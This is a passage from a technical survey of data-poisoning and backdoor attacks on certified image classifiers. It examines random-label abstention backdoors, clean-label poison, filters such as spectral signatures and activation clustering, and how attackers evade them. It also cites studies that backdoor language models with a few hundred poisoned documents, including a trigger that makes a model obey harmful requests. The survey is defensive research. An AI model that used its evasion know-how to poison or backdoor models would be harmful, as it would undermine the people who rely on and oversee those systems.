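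Label checks cannot detect clean-label poison, such as that of Mehra and colleagues, because every label is correct. In their attack, larger changes to the images shrank the certificates further but left visible distortions. The attack also works with little poison when it targets a single test image. Altering 500 bird images, 1% of CIFAR-10, cut the target's certified radius from 0.63 to 0.26, on average over five targets.

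### Finding the direction in which poison stands out

A defender who cannot rely on labels can look at how the network represents each sample. A network's inner layers turn an image into a list of numbers, its features, from which the last layer computes the scores. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, observed that a conventional backdoor leaves a trace in these features. The trigger is a strong clue to the attacker's chosen class, so training amplifies it. Their filter works as follows:

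1. Train a network on all the data, poison included.
2. For each label, collect the features of every sample with that label and subtract their average.
3. Find the direction in which these features vary most.
4. Score each sample by the square of its distance from the average along that direction.
5. Remove the samples with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the most poisoned samples the defender expects.
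6. Train a new network on the rest.

Tran and colleagues tested the filter on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, by adding 250 or 500 triggered images with the same wrong label. In many runs the filter removed all of them. In the worst run it missed 57 of 250. Even then, the retrained network misclassified only 2.0% of triggered test images as the target class, compared with 74.2% before filtering and 1.2% for a network trained without poison. A conventional backdoor can therefore fail even if the filter misses some of the poison, but this does not show how much poison is harmless when the attacker needs only to reduce a margin.

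The filter also removes many clean images. Because the defender does not know which label the attacker chose, the filter removes samples from every class. If the defender expects at most 250 poisoned images, the filter deletes 375 images from each of ten classes, so at least 3,500 of the 3,750 deleted images are clean.

The method relies on each poisoned label containing two well-separated groups. Tran and colleagues proved how far apart they must be for the filter to be sure of telling them apart. Let p be the share of poison among the samples with one label, and let s be the largest standard deviation of either group's features in any direction. It is enough if the distance between the two groups' averages is at least

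s√(6/p)

This condition is much harder to meet when the attacker spreads the poison over all labels. MNIST has about 6,000 training images per digit. If all 600 poisoned samples had the same label, p would be 9.1% and the required distance about 8s. With random labels, each class gets only about 60 poisoned samples, so p falls to 1% and the required distance rises to about 25s. The filter can still succeed when the condition is not met, but the proof does not guarantee that it will.

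Random labels also remove the reason for the trace, because amplifying a trigger that does not point to any class does not help the network identify the class. However, a network that returns flat scores whenever the trigger appears must still detect the trigger, and this could distinguish the triggered samples from the rest. The theory does not establish which effect is stronger.

### Splitting each class into two clusters

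Activation clustering, by Chen and colleagues, also trains a network on the untrusted data, then examines one class at a time. It reduces the last hidden layer's outputs to ten numbers per sample and splits the class into two groups with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. Poisoned and clean samples should fall into different groups because different features lead the network to give them the same label.

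K-means always returns two groups, even if the class is clean, so the defender must decide whether one of them is poison. Chen and colleagues found that clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, while a class with 15% poison usually split 85 to 15. Their most reliable test was to train a new model without the suspicious group and use it to classify that group. They then divided the number of samples classified as their training label by the number classified as the most common other class. A ratio below one indicates poison.

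With 10% of every MNIST class poisoned, the method separated poisoned from clean digits with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. Poisoning all ten classes is therefore not enough by itself to defeat the method. Mixing sources is not enough either, since accuracy stayed at 99.97% when the poison labelled "0" consisted of sevens, eights and nines.

The random-label attack differs from these tests mainly in how little poison each class contains. K-means searches for the split that most reduces distances within groups, and isolating a tiny group reduces them little. If a class has a bell-shaped spread with standard deviation s in its widest direction, and a fraction p of the class is poisoned, cutting it down the middle reduces these distances more than isolating the poison does, unless the poison lies more than about 0.8s/√p from the centre of the clean data.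 That distance is about 2.5s when 10% of the class is poisoned, but 8s at 1%. A subtle trigger can also make the poison harder to separate. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that poisoned and clean features do not separate well on CIFAR-10 if the trigger is a single pixel.

Even if k-means did isolate the poison, the reclassification test would be less decisive. Among 60 poisoned digits randomly labeled "3", about six really are threes, and each other digit also appears about six times. The group would therefore score close to one, the recommended threshold, whereas conventional poison usually scored close to zero. Clean groups scored at least 3.5 in the experiments, so a defender who expected random labels could raise the threshold.

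### A test on random labels

*Untargeted Backdoor Watermark* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2022) provides direct evidence on how both feature filters cope with triggered samples that have random labels. The watermark is meant to help dataset owners prove that somebody trained a model on their data without permission. Li, Bai and colleagues put a trigger on 10% of the training images in CIFAR-10 and gave those images random labels, much as Lorenz and colleagues did. They also built a version with correct labels and changes too small to see, because users who examined the images and labels might spot the first version.

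They then ran spectral signatures and activation clustering with default settings and measured what share of the removed samples were poisoned. A filter that removed samples at random would score about 10%:

| Poison | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 10.96% | 52.61% |
| Correct labels | 9.40% | 20.51% |

Spectral signatures did no better than chance. Activation clustering did about five times better on random labels, but nearly half of the samples it removed were clean. Li and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the poisoned samples scatter through the feature space instead of forming one cluster. This would fit the argument above.

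The experiment's scores measure how many of the removed samples were poisoned but not how many poisoned samples remained, so they can't be compared with the remainders worked out for MNIST. Li and colleagues also measured misclassification and did not run a certifier. Their poison ratio was about ten times the 1% that Lorenz and colleagues needed, and less poison should be harder for both filters to find.

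### Attackers who know the filter

Most filters of this kind depend on poison lying far from clean data, as *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) notes, and an attacker can avoid that. Koh and colleagues demonstrated this in 2018 against five filters. The filters removed samples that

- lay far from the centre of their class
- lay far from it along the line between the two class centres
- had a high loss under a model trained on all the data, which is close to a label check
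- did not fit the main directions of variation in the data
- lay far from their five nearest neighbours.

Older attacks that ignored these filters failed against them. Koh and colleagues evaded the nearest-neighbour filter by placing poisoned points close together, so that each had other poisoned points as neighbours. For the less sensitive filters, they turned the filter's rule into a constraint and searched for the most damaging points that still satisfied it. By adding 3% poison, they raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%.

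These results are from linear classifiers, and the attacker knew the training procedure, the clean data and the test set. The attack also aimed to cause wrong answers rather than abstentions. Its method should apply to abstention attacks more readily than its figures, because Mehra and colleagues already generate their poison by solving an optimisation problem, and an attacker could add a filter's rule as another constraint.

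Feature filters for neural networks have a similar weakness. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes poison that lies among the clean images of the target class in feature space. The experimenters tested the spectral-signature filter on 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. They specified which class contained the poison and let the filter flag 135 images. For most pairs of classes it caught no poisoned images, and in the best case it caught almost half. Researchers still use the filter. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models that process program code, where backdoors succeeded every time even with 1% of the data poisoned.

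An attacker could also make random labels less conspicuous by using only two classes instead of all ten, since certification fails when any other class comes too close to the top score. For example, labeling half of the triggered fours "4" and the other half "9" would push those two scores together. Half of the poison would then have correct labels, and the rest would look like ordinary mistakes. A screening model trained on this data would also give both labels about the same probability, so it would be unlikely to flag either. Nobody seems to have tried this variation, but a fair test of a label check should include it.

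### Why percentages can mislead

Souly and colleagues found that percentages are the wrong measure for language models, although developers usually describe a filter by the percentage of poison it removes and an attack by the percentage of data it needs. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and gave the larger models proportionally more text. Each poisoned document contained the start of a real document, a trigger phrase and then several hundred randomly chosen tokens, the word fragments that such models process and generate. The aim was to make the model output gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger.

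With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poison made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The attack failed with 100 documents. The same pattern held in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. When Souly and colleagues trained a model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

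Like the attack of Lorenz and colleagues, the gibberish attack teaches a model that anything may follow the trigger. But Souly and colleagues did not study image classifiers or certificates, and the number of samples an attacker needs may depend on the task. A direct test would keep the number of poisoned images fixed, add increasing numbers of clean ones, and measure the abstention rate on triggered inputs.

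If the pattern holds for certified classifiers, large datasets will be harder to screen. Suppose 300 poisoned samples are still enough in a set of a million images with ten equally common classes. They would make up 0.03% of the data, compared with 0.5% on MNIST. For spectral signatures, the distance that guarantees detection would be about four times as large. A label check that wrongly flagged 1% of the clean images would flag about 10,000 of them, so even if it caught all the poison, only about one in every 34 flagged images would be poisoned.

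Even a filter that removes 99% of the poison may not be enough, because an attacker who can plant 25,000 documents would still have 250 left. Defenders should therefore estimate how many poisoned samples could get past the filter and compare this with the smallest number that has worked in an attack. The limits of certificates based on partitioning the training data, which a later section explains, are also expressed as a number of samples.

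## Choosing a training method

Some poisoned data will get past the filters and into training. Developers of certified classifiers usually use robust training, which prepares the network for altered inputs at run time, because the certifier can certify few predictions from a network trained the ordinary way. If robust training also protected against altered training data, defenders would need nothing extra at this stage.

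Robust training may protect against poison designed for ordinary training. Mehra and colleagues made clean-label poison to reduce an ordinarily trained network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 ships. Accuracy fell from 92.7% to 0.4% when the victim used ordinary training, but by less than five percentage points when the victim used any of three robust methods on the same data. However, an attacker can also design poison for robust training, and attacks on certification target the margin rather than accuracy.

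### Losses that anticipate altered inputs

Robust training adjusts the weights to keep the loss low under the worst allowed change to each training image. Finding that change is as hard as certification, so every method relies on an estimate.

Adversarial training may underestimate the worst-case loss because its search can miss the worst image in the perturbation set. For each image, the search, called projected gradient descent (PGD), takes several small steps that increase the loss and moves the image back into the set whenever a step leaves it. The network then trains on the altered image. Lorenz and colleagues gave the original and altered images equal weight. A low adversarial loss therefore does not prove that a network is robust. Brau and colleagues point out that a network can be robust even if there is no way to prove it.

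Bound-based training errs by overestimating the worst-case loss. For each wrong class, a certifier computes a lower bound on the correct class's lead in score, and the loss is calculated from these bounds. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) explain in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that the result can never be smaller than the true worst-case loss. Suppose there are two classes and the correct one leads by 2.0 on the original image. PGD finds an altered image with a lead of 1.2, and the certifier guarantees a lead of at least 0.3. With the usual loss, ln(1 + e^(−lead)), the adversarial estimate is 0.26 and the bound-based estimate is 0.55, and the true worst-case loss lies somewhere between them.

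CROWN-IBP, the bound-based method that Lorenz and colleagues tested, saves time by combining two certifiers. It uses simple ranges (interval bound propagation, or IBP) for the inner layers and CROWN's linear bounds for the final scores. Methods of this family minimise

κ × (loss on the original image) + (1 − κ) × (bound-based loss)

The original procedure for training with ranges lowers κ from 1 to 0 while increasing the perturbation radius to its final size, so the network learns to classify before it learns to be certifiable.

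Randomised smoothing needs a network that classifies noisy images well. Mehra and colleagues tested three ways to train one. In the table, η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, p(x) is the probability the network gives to the correct class, and p̄(x) is the average of that probability over several noisy copies of x:

| Method | Loss for one training image x |
|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation | −ln p(x + η) |
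| MACER | −ln p̄(x) + (λσ/2) × max(γ − ξ, 0) |
| SmoothAdv | the largest −ln p̄(x′) for any x′ within a set distance of x |

Gaussian augmentation trains on noisy images. SmoothAdv is adversarial training for the smoothed classifier. MACER is designed to enlarge the certified radius itself, which is σξ/2, where ξ is Φ⁻¹(p̄) for the correct class minus Φ⁻¹(p̄) for the runner-up. It adds a penalty, with weight λ, only when the smoothed classifier already gets the image right and ξ is below γ. With γ = 8 and σ = 0.25, ξ is below γ whenever the radius is below 1.

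### Random labels against three training methods

Lorenz and colleagues ran the indirect attack, with 1% of randomly labelled poison, against ordinary, adversarial and bound-based training. The table gives certified robustness on triggered inputs in per cent:

| Training | Digits, ε = 0.02, no attack | Digits, poisoned | Signs, ε = 0.005, no attack | Signs, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.3 | 15.6 | 47.3 | 13.1 |
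| Adversarial | 92.3 | 15.7 | 63.1 | 17.5 |
| Bound-based | 97.2 | 33.8 | 83.0 | 40.8 |

Adversarial training did not protect against the attack. On digits, 17% of certificates survived with adversarial training and 18% with ordinary training. On traffic signs, 28% survived with either method. Adversarial training scored higher on poisoned signs only because it started higher. A larger traffic-sign network with adversarial training also lost certificates. At ε = 0.003, it certified 50% of clean signs and 32% of triggered ones.

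Under attack, bound-based training kept 35% of its certificates on digits and 49% on signs. Two apparently identical experiments on digits differed by twelve points, so chance variation between trainings could explain part of the gain there, but the gain appears on both datasets. With DeepPoly as the certifier, bound-based training also kept about twice as many triggered digits certified as either of the other methods. Even with bound-based training, a system would abstain on 66% of triggered digits and 59% of triggered signs, compared with 3% and 17% without the attack.

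The defender would also find the attack harder to notice with bound-based training. On clean traffic signs, poisoning lowered certified robustness by only one point with it, from 83.2% to 82.2%, compared with about eight points with ordinary training. A defender who compares models trained with and without a suspicious source would probably dismiss such a small change.

### Certificates for wrong answers

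At larger radii, bound-based training seems to stop the attack from forcing abstentions. At ε = 0.05, the certifier certified 93.6% of triggered digits, compared with 94.8% without poison, but accuracy on triggered digits averaged only 8.8%.

Lorenz and colleagues trained a separate model for each of five radii. If the 8.8% is the mean accuracy of all five, the model for ε = 0.05 classified at most 44% of triggered digits correctly (5 × 8.8%), and only if the other four got every one wrong. Since 93.6% of its predictions had certificates, at least 49.6% of triggered digits received a certified wrong label, or about 85% if its accuracy was close to the mean. Without poison, bound-based training averaged 98.8% accuracy on the same digits, so certified errors were rare.

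The same reasoning makes the gain at ε = 0.02 less convincing. Certified accuracy cannot exceed accuracy, so if that model also classified about 8.8% of triggered digits correctly, at least 25% of all triggered digits received certified wrong labels. Ordinary training certified 15.6% and classified 29.3% correctly, so it might have produced just as many certified correct answers. For traffic signs, the bound-based models certified 36.5% of triggered inputs on average over two radii but classified only 29.1% correctly, so at least 7.4% received certified wrong labels.

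Other training methods also produce certified errors. After ordinary training on poisoned digits, the certifier certified 53.6% of triggered inputs at ε = 0.01. Ordinary training doesn't use the radius, so accuracy should have been close to the mean of 29.3%. About 24% of triggered inputs would then be certified but misclassified. These errors disappear at larger radii because the certifier can certify almost no inputs there.

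Lorenz and colleagues conjecture that the bound-based loss rewards a wide gap between the predicted class and the rest so strongly that accuracy drops. Random labels don't favor any class on triggered inputs, so the network may learn to predict an arbitrary one robustly.

Even a small gap between the top two scores can be enough. Among 600 randomly labelled images, chance might give the most common label 70 images and the next 65. A network that matched these frequencies would score the first class ln(70/65), or 0.07, above the second. An ordinary network's score ranges are probably much wider than this, so the certifier would abstain. Bound-based training narrows the ranges even on triggered images, because wide ranges increase its loss whatever the label. If each range were only 0.03 wide, the certifier would certify the same class for every triggered digit, and about 10% of those predictions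 would be correct by chance. This explanation fits the measured 8.8%, but nobody has tested it. One test would be to check which classes the model predicts on triggered inputs and how far each scores above the next class.

Whatever the cause, certified wrong answers are less safe than abstentions. Of 1,000 triggered digits, the bound-based model at ε = 0.05 would send 64 to the fallback and return at least 496 certified wrong answers. A self-driving car that abstains on a sign with a sticker asks its driver to take over, but one that certifies a wrong reading acts on it without alerting the driver. Because an attack meant to force abstentions can cause these errors while the abstention rate looks normal, defenders should count certified errors separately from abstentions.

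Newer bound-based methods might behave differently. SABR computes bounds over only a small part of the perturbation set, centred on an altered image found with PGD. MTL-IBP minimises α × (bound-based loss) + (1 − α) × (adversarial loss). No published work appears to test either method against random labels. If emphasising the bounds strongly in training causes the certified errors, a smaller α should reduce them, but it would also make MTL-IBP more like adversarial training, which let the attack cause more abstentions.

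The results for CROWN-IBP remain relevant because it is still competitive. Kaulen and colleagues tried many settings for each method and found that all of them performed about equally well on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. At 2/255, better settings raised CROWN-IBP's clean accuracy by nearly six percentage points over the best earlier results. They recommend comparing methods over the full range of trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy instead of at one setting. A defender worried about poisoning would also have to measure how the classifier behaves on triggered inputs, which neither accuracy covers.

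### Triggers outside the perturbation set

Robust training makes the network ignore small changes, but a trigger can be large. The white square changes the black corner pixels of a digit by 1.0, twenty times the largest radius in these experiments. It changes 16 pixels by 1 each, so its ℓ2 length is 4, while the smoothing experiments use radii of about 1.5 or less. A network can therefore be robust around every clean image and still treat triggered images differently.

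Experiments on conventional backdoors confirm that the type of change used in training matters. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) poisoned CIFAR-10 with a 3 × 3 pixel checkerboard patch. Under ordinary ℓ∞ adversarial training, the backdoor became stronger as the training radius grew to 12/255. At that radius, it worked on every triggered image, even though clean accuracy had fallen to about 80%. It stopped working only at 16/255, where clean accuracy was about 70%.

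The researchers then tried spatial adversarial training, which distorts a small patch by moving pixels slightly instead of changing their values. The backdoor worked on only 3% of triggered images, with 84% clean accuracy. Random movements that reduced clean accuracy by the same amount left the backdoor working 45% of the time, so training needed to search for the worst movements. Spatial training did not stop triggers spread faintly over the whole image, but ℓ∞ training did. Combining the two reduced the average success rate of seven backdoors on CIFAR-10 from 97.2% to 2.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.4% to 81.6%. On CIFAR-100, with a 3 × 3 patch, clean accuracy fell from 76.7% to 55.9%.

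It is unclear whether spatial training would help against abstention attacks. Gao and colleagues measured wrong predictions and did not run a certifier. The trigger used by Lorenz and colleagues, a solid white square, might still work, because a small movement scrambles a checkerboard but leaves most of a white square white. Spatial training also does not tighten a certifier's bounds, so the defender would have to combine it with bound-based training and accept the loss of accuracy from both.

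### Smoothing under clean-label poison

The poison of Mehra and colleagues has no trigger, and its changes are small enough to fall within the range that robust training covers. Even so, it succeeded against all three smoothing methods. These are the results for CIFAR-10 ships at σ = 0.25, with separate poison made for each method:

| Training | Average certified radius, clean data | Average certified radius, poisoned data | Correct with some certificate, clean data | Correct with some certificate, poisoned data |
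|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation | 0.521 | 0.059 | 86% | 27% |
| MACER | 0.593 | 0.379 | 84% | 72% |
| SmoothAdv | 0.504 | 0.271 | 79% | 56% |

On ships at σ = 0.25, MACER kept 64% of its radius, SmoothAdv 54% and Gaussian augmentation 11%. SmoothAdv did better on MNIST at the same σ, keeping 75% to MACER's 47%. A defender who picked MACER for its result on ships could be choosing the weaker method for another dataset.

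The attacks also differed in strength. To save computation, Mehra and colleagues designed the MACER poison against a version that averaged two noisy copies of each image, while the victim's version averaged sixteen. For SmoothAdv, they replaced the hardest part of the attacker's problem with an approximation. An attacker with more computation might do more damage to both methods, so these figures are lower limits.

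Keeping the training method secret is unlikely to help. Poison made for any of the three methods also shrank certificates under the other two, and poison made for Gaussian augmentation, the simplest, was especially effective. It also transferred from a 20-layer network to 56-layer and 110-layer networks.

A defender cannot tell from the average certified radius how often a system will abstain. If the system requires a radius of 0.25, a model that certifies every input at 0.3 never abstains. A model that certifies half its inputs at 0.6 and the rest not at all has the same average radius but abstains half the time. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) proved in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that even a classifier that always predicts the same class can reach an arbitrarily large average radius if it classifies enough noisy copies. At σ = 1 with 100,000 noisy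 copies, raising the correct class's share of the votes from 99% to 99.9% adds as much radius as raising it from 0% to 76%.

Developers have tuned smoothing methods to raise the average certified radius. Sun and colleagues found that recent methods do better than Gaussian augmentation on easy images and worse on hard ones. MACER's penalty, for example, skips misclassified images. A method could therefore look resistant to poisoning because it protects the easiest images in the target class, even though the system abstains on the others. Defenders should compare methods by certified accuracy at the radius their system requires.

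Mehra and colleagues also tested weight regularisation, which adds a penalty for large weights to the loss and so discourages the network from relying heavily on any one feature. Strong regularisation without noisy training made the model hard to poison, but accuracy on clean images of the target digit fell from 99% to 92%. With Gaussian augmentation at σ = 0.5, strong regularisation reduced the average radius on clean data from 1.48 to 0.85, almost as large a drop as poisoning caused in the unregularised model, where the radius fell to 0.73.

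### Poison made for adversarial training

Other researchers have attacked adversarial training directly. *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (2021) describes what it presents as the first poison to break adversarial training. Earlier poisons had worked only against ordinary training. The new poison was still meant to reduce accuracy. In *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) attacked robustness instead, which is closer to an attack on certificates.

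The poison makes training images easier to classify. The attacker trains a slightly robust network, then changes each image a little so that this network becomes more confident of the correct class. This strengthens features that help prediction but that small changes can reverse. A simple model shows why adversarial training then fails. Suppose one feature averages 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and many weak features average only 0.1 and −0.1. Adversarial training with radius 0.2 moves every feature 0.2 towards the wrong class. This turns 0.1 into −0.1, so the network learns to ignore the weak features. But if the attacker first moves them 0.2 towards the correct class, 0.1 becomes 0.3. Adversarial training then lowers it only to 0.1, so the network relies on the weak features just as an ordinary network would.

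On CIFAR-10, poisoning the training images with changes of at most 8/255 lowered accuracy under a run-time attack from 50.6% to 37.6% when the model was trained at the same radius. Clean accuracy rose from 82.2% to 88.1%, so a defender who checked only clean accuracy would think the data had improved the model. Tao and colleagues raised accuracy under attack to 52.9% by training at 14/255, which lowered clean accuracy to 80.0%. They also proved that doubling the radius is always enough if the poison's changes are no larger than ε, the largest run-time change the defender wants to resist. Any altered version of a clean image lies within ε of that image, which lies within ε of its poisoned copy, so training at 2ε around the poisoned copy covers the altered version. The proof does not cover a white square, whose changes are much larger than ε. A later section discusses further questions about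 training a certified classifier to a larger radius.

This attack also needs far more poison than random labels do. Tao and colleagues normally altered the whole training set. When 80% of it stayed clean, robustness was 50.6%, the same as with no poison. The main danger is therefore a supplier who provides most of the data. However, *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks* (2023) reports that visible stickers can reduce an adversarially trained model's accuracy even when only some of the training images carry them.

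Most later work concerns "unlearnable examples", images that their owners alter slightly so that nobody can train an accurate model on them without permission. In this setting, the person who wants to use the data is the one who applies adversarial training. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) shows that its success depends strongly on the radius. With one type of poison of size 8/255, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 18.6% after adversarial training at 3/255 but 69.9% at 4/255. It peaked at 76.5% at 6/255 and fell to 61.7% at 16/255. Another type, designed to withstand adversarial training, still limited accuracy to 46.0% at 4/255 but stopped working at 6/255. In *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024), larger poison changes led to lower robustness. A defender therefore has to guess the size of the poison, and guessing too high also lowers accuracy.

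Newer poisons reportedly hold up better against adversarial training. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports 74.5% accuracy after adversarial training on its poison, 21.5% below the result for clean data. Part of this gap may exist because adversarial training normally lowers accuracy, since the clean-data result appears to come from ordinary training. In *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026) make the features of images within each class more alike, so that what a network learns from the poisoned images is of little use on clean ones. Their method reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy from 94.5% to 10.0% after ordinary training, and they report that it also lowers accuracy more than earlier poisons do under adversarial training.

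Despite this, *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (2026) calls adversarial training a powerful remedy for most attacks, including poisoning. This is reasonable for attacks that make small changes to reduce accuracy, provided the training radius is large enough. But the claim does not hold for attacks that use random labels with a visible trigger, where adversarial training saved no more certificates than ordinary training.

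Defenders could also train the classifier on poisoned data so that it learns to resist poisoning. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) adapts adversarial training to do this and reports success against several poisoning attacks on image classifiers. A version for certified classifiers would have to expose the network to poison that shrinks its margins and teach it to keep them large. Nobody appears to have built one, and generating such poison throughout training could take too much computation for large datasets.

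## Inspecting and repairing a trained model

A company that buys a finished model may never see the training data, so it can only examine the model itself. A company that trains its own model can do the same to catch poison that its data filter missed. Lorenz and colleagues tested their attack against three existing backdoor defences that operate on a trained model. Neural Cleanse and trojan network detection look for signs of a backdoor, while fine-pruning tries to remove it. Apart from the comparison of training methods, these appear to be the only direct tests of a defence against backdoors that cause abstention.

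### Detectors that look for a target label

Neural Cleanse detects conventional backdoors by looking for a label that unusually small changes to an image can produce. If a small white square makes a network classify every digit as a "7", the defender can turn any clean digit into a "7" by changing a few pixels, whereas the other labels require larger changes. For each label, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change that makes the network give that label to every image in a clean set. In this example, the change might cover about 60 pixels for each of the other nine labels but only 16 for "7". The label "7" is then an outlier, and the 16-pixel pattern probably resembles the trigger. Later stages of the method use the pattern to remove the backdoor.

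On a network with the abstention backdoor, no label stood out. Random labels don't pull triggered images towards any one class, so they create no shortcut. Without a pattern, Lorenz and colleagues could not run the repair stages. Li and colleagues, whose dataset watermark also used random labels, got a similar result on a larger network trained on CIFAR-10. For a conventional backdoor, Neural Cleanse produced a pattern much like the real trigger, but for the watermark it produced only meaningless patterns.

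Some neurons in a backdoored network respond unusually strongly to the trigger. Trojan network detection constructs an input that excites such neurons and compares the resulting class scores with those of an ordinary image. It flags the model if any score rises by more than a set threshold. The detector failed on the abstention backdoor, where all the scores changed by similar amounts.

This result is hard to interpret. If every score moved by the same amount in the same direction, the margin would stay the same and the certificate might well survive. Either some scores rose while others fell, or the constructed input did not activate the backdoor. Lorenz and colleagues published no detection scores for either method and did not specify which of their attacks produced the networks they inspected, so readers cannot tell whether a lower threshold would have detected the backdoor.

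Li and colleagues tried two more checks on their watermark. Saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most influence the prediction, highlighted the trigger for a conventional backdoor but mostly the object's outline for random labels. The other check, STRIP, blends a suspicious image with other images and measures how much the predictions vary. A conventional trigger forces the same label each time, so the entropy of the predictions was only 0.009, compared with 1.54 for random labels. It is unclear whether a defender could flag unusually high entropy instead, because clean images also give varied predictions when blended with others, and the experiment included no figure for them.

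The direct attack with four loss terms should be even harder for these detectors to catch, because the model still classifies 98.6% of triggered inputs correctly. A detector that searches for wrong predictions would find almost none. The next section covers searching for changes that shrink the margin, which suits this attack better.

### Removing inactive neurons

Fine-pruning needs a small set of images that the defender knows are clean. The defender runs these images through the network, removes the neurons with the lowest average activation, and retrains the rest on the same images. The method targets neurons that stay inactive on clean images because they may respond only to the trigger.

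The method's inventors pruned the last convolutional layer. The digit network of Lorenz and colleagues has no such layer, so they pruned the last hidden layer, which has 128 neurons. The network had gone through ordinary training with 1% randomly labelled poison. These are the results at ε = 0.02, in per cent, with certified robustness converted to abstention rates:

| Neurons removed | Accuracy, clean | Abstention, clean | Accuracy, triggered | Abstention, triggered |
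|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.4 | 13.4 | 29.3 | 84.4 |
| 25% | 98.5 | 12.5 | 25.2 | 63.7 |
| 50% | 98.3 | 11.0 | 36.4 | 68.2 |
| 75% | 97.8 | 9.2 | 63.6 | 62.0 |

Removing 96 of the 128 neurons cut abstention on triggered digits from 84.4% to 62.0% and hardly affected clean accuracy. An unattacked model abstains on 11.7% of triggered digits, so pruning reversed less than a third of the increase caused by the attack. The 22-point drop is larger than the 12-point gap between two apparently identical experiments, but abstention does not fall steadily as more neurons are removed. Repeating the experiment could easily change the ranking of the three pruning levels.

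Some of the recovered certificates are for wrong answers. With a quarter of the neurons removed, the certifier certified 36.3% of triggered digits, but the network classified only 25.2% correctly, so at least 11.1% received a certified wrong label. With three quarters removed, certified accuracy could be anywhere between 1.6% and 38.0%. A defender who looked only at the abstention rate would consider the two settings almost equal, although their accuracy on triggered digits differs by 38 points.

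The experiment also doesn't show whether the pruning or the retraining helped. The figures for 0% pruning match those of the undefended model in the main experiment, so there is no result for retraining alone. There is no result for an unpoisoned network either. Abstention on clean digits fell from 13.4% to 9.2%, which suggests that the procedure makes the network somewhat easier to certify, with or without a backdoor.

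Fine-pruning may work poorly against this attack. A conventional backdoor has to add strong evidence for one class, which a few dedicated neurons can do. An attack that causes abstention only has to weaken the evidence for the correct class, perhaps by suppressing neurons that the network also uses for clean images. Pruning by average activation would keep those neurons. Nobody has checked which neurons respond to the trigger, or tried pruning the earlier layers.

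The result covers one small network, one radius and the indirect attack. A supplier who controls training could probably make the attack stronger, for example by pruning the network during training and computing the backdoor loss on the pruned network, so that the backdoor would not depend on inactive neurons.

### Repairs on other backdoors without a target

Other researchers have tried to repair larger networks with similar backdoors, but they counted wrong or missing answers and did not run a certifier. The random-label watermark of Li and colleagues made a CIFAR-10 network misclassify 92.3% of triggered test images. Retraining the network's final layers for 100 passes over a clean tenth of the training data left more than 55% misclassified. Pruning the last convolutional layer left more than 50% misclassified, even when they pruned so much that accuracy on clean images was low.

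They also tested two more elaborate repairs. Mode connectivity repair trains a path of models between two versions of the network and picks one from the middle. Neural attention distillation retrains a copy on clean data and then trains the original to match the copy's internal responses. The results in per cent were:

| Repair | Random labels: clean accuracy | Random labels: triggered images misclassified | Correct labels: clean accuracy | Correct labels: triggered images misclassified |
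|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.6 | 92.3 | 87.0 | 89.8 |
| Mode connectivity repair | 88.2 | 96.2 | 86.2 | 79.1 |
| Neural attention distillation | 68.0 | 99.4 | 77.1 | 36.0 |

Both repairs made the random-label backdoor worse. Distillation reduced the version with correct labels and faint changes, but clean accuracy fell by ten points. Li and colleagues suggest that the repairs failed because both include retraining on clean data, which had already proved ineffective. This is plausible, because clean images don't contain the trigger, so retraining on them doesn't directly teach the network to respond to it differently.

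These figures are hard to convert into abstention rates. If a repair puts the correct class just ahead of the others, the image counts as repaired in this experiment, but a certifier would still abstain on it. The certifier might also certify some of the misclassified images. A repaired model that misclassifies 55% of triggered images could therefore abstain on more or less than 55% of them.

Object detectors have also resisted repair. Luo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Untargeted Backdoor Attack Against Object Detection*, made detectors overlook any object with a white patch. They added the patch to 5% of the training samples and shrank the boxes marking the objects in them to zero size. On objects with the patch, an attacked Faster R-CNN, a common model, had a detection score of 10.6 out of 100, compared with 35.2 for an unattacked model. Retraining on clean images left the score below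 15, and pruning lowered it further. The attack also worked with a printed patch and a phone camera. However, overlooking an object differs from abstaining, because the system doesn't detect that anything is missing and never calls the fallback.

Random-label backdoors may work better on some kinds of data than on others. In *X-Mark* (Kulkarni, Guo and Huang, 2026), a study of watermarks for chest X-rays, the random-label watermark succeeded on only 22.45% of triggered images. This doesn't show that certified classifiers for X-rays would be safe, because each diagnosis in that dataset is a yes-or-no label. A completely unsure network would still be right about half the time, so a measure based on wrong answers can miss most of the loss of margin.

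### What a few triggered examples would change

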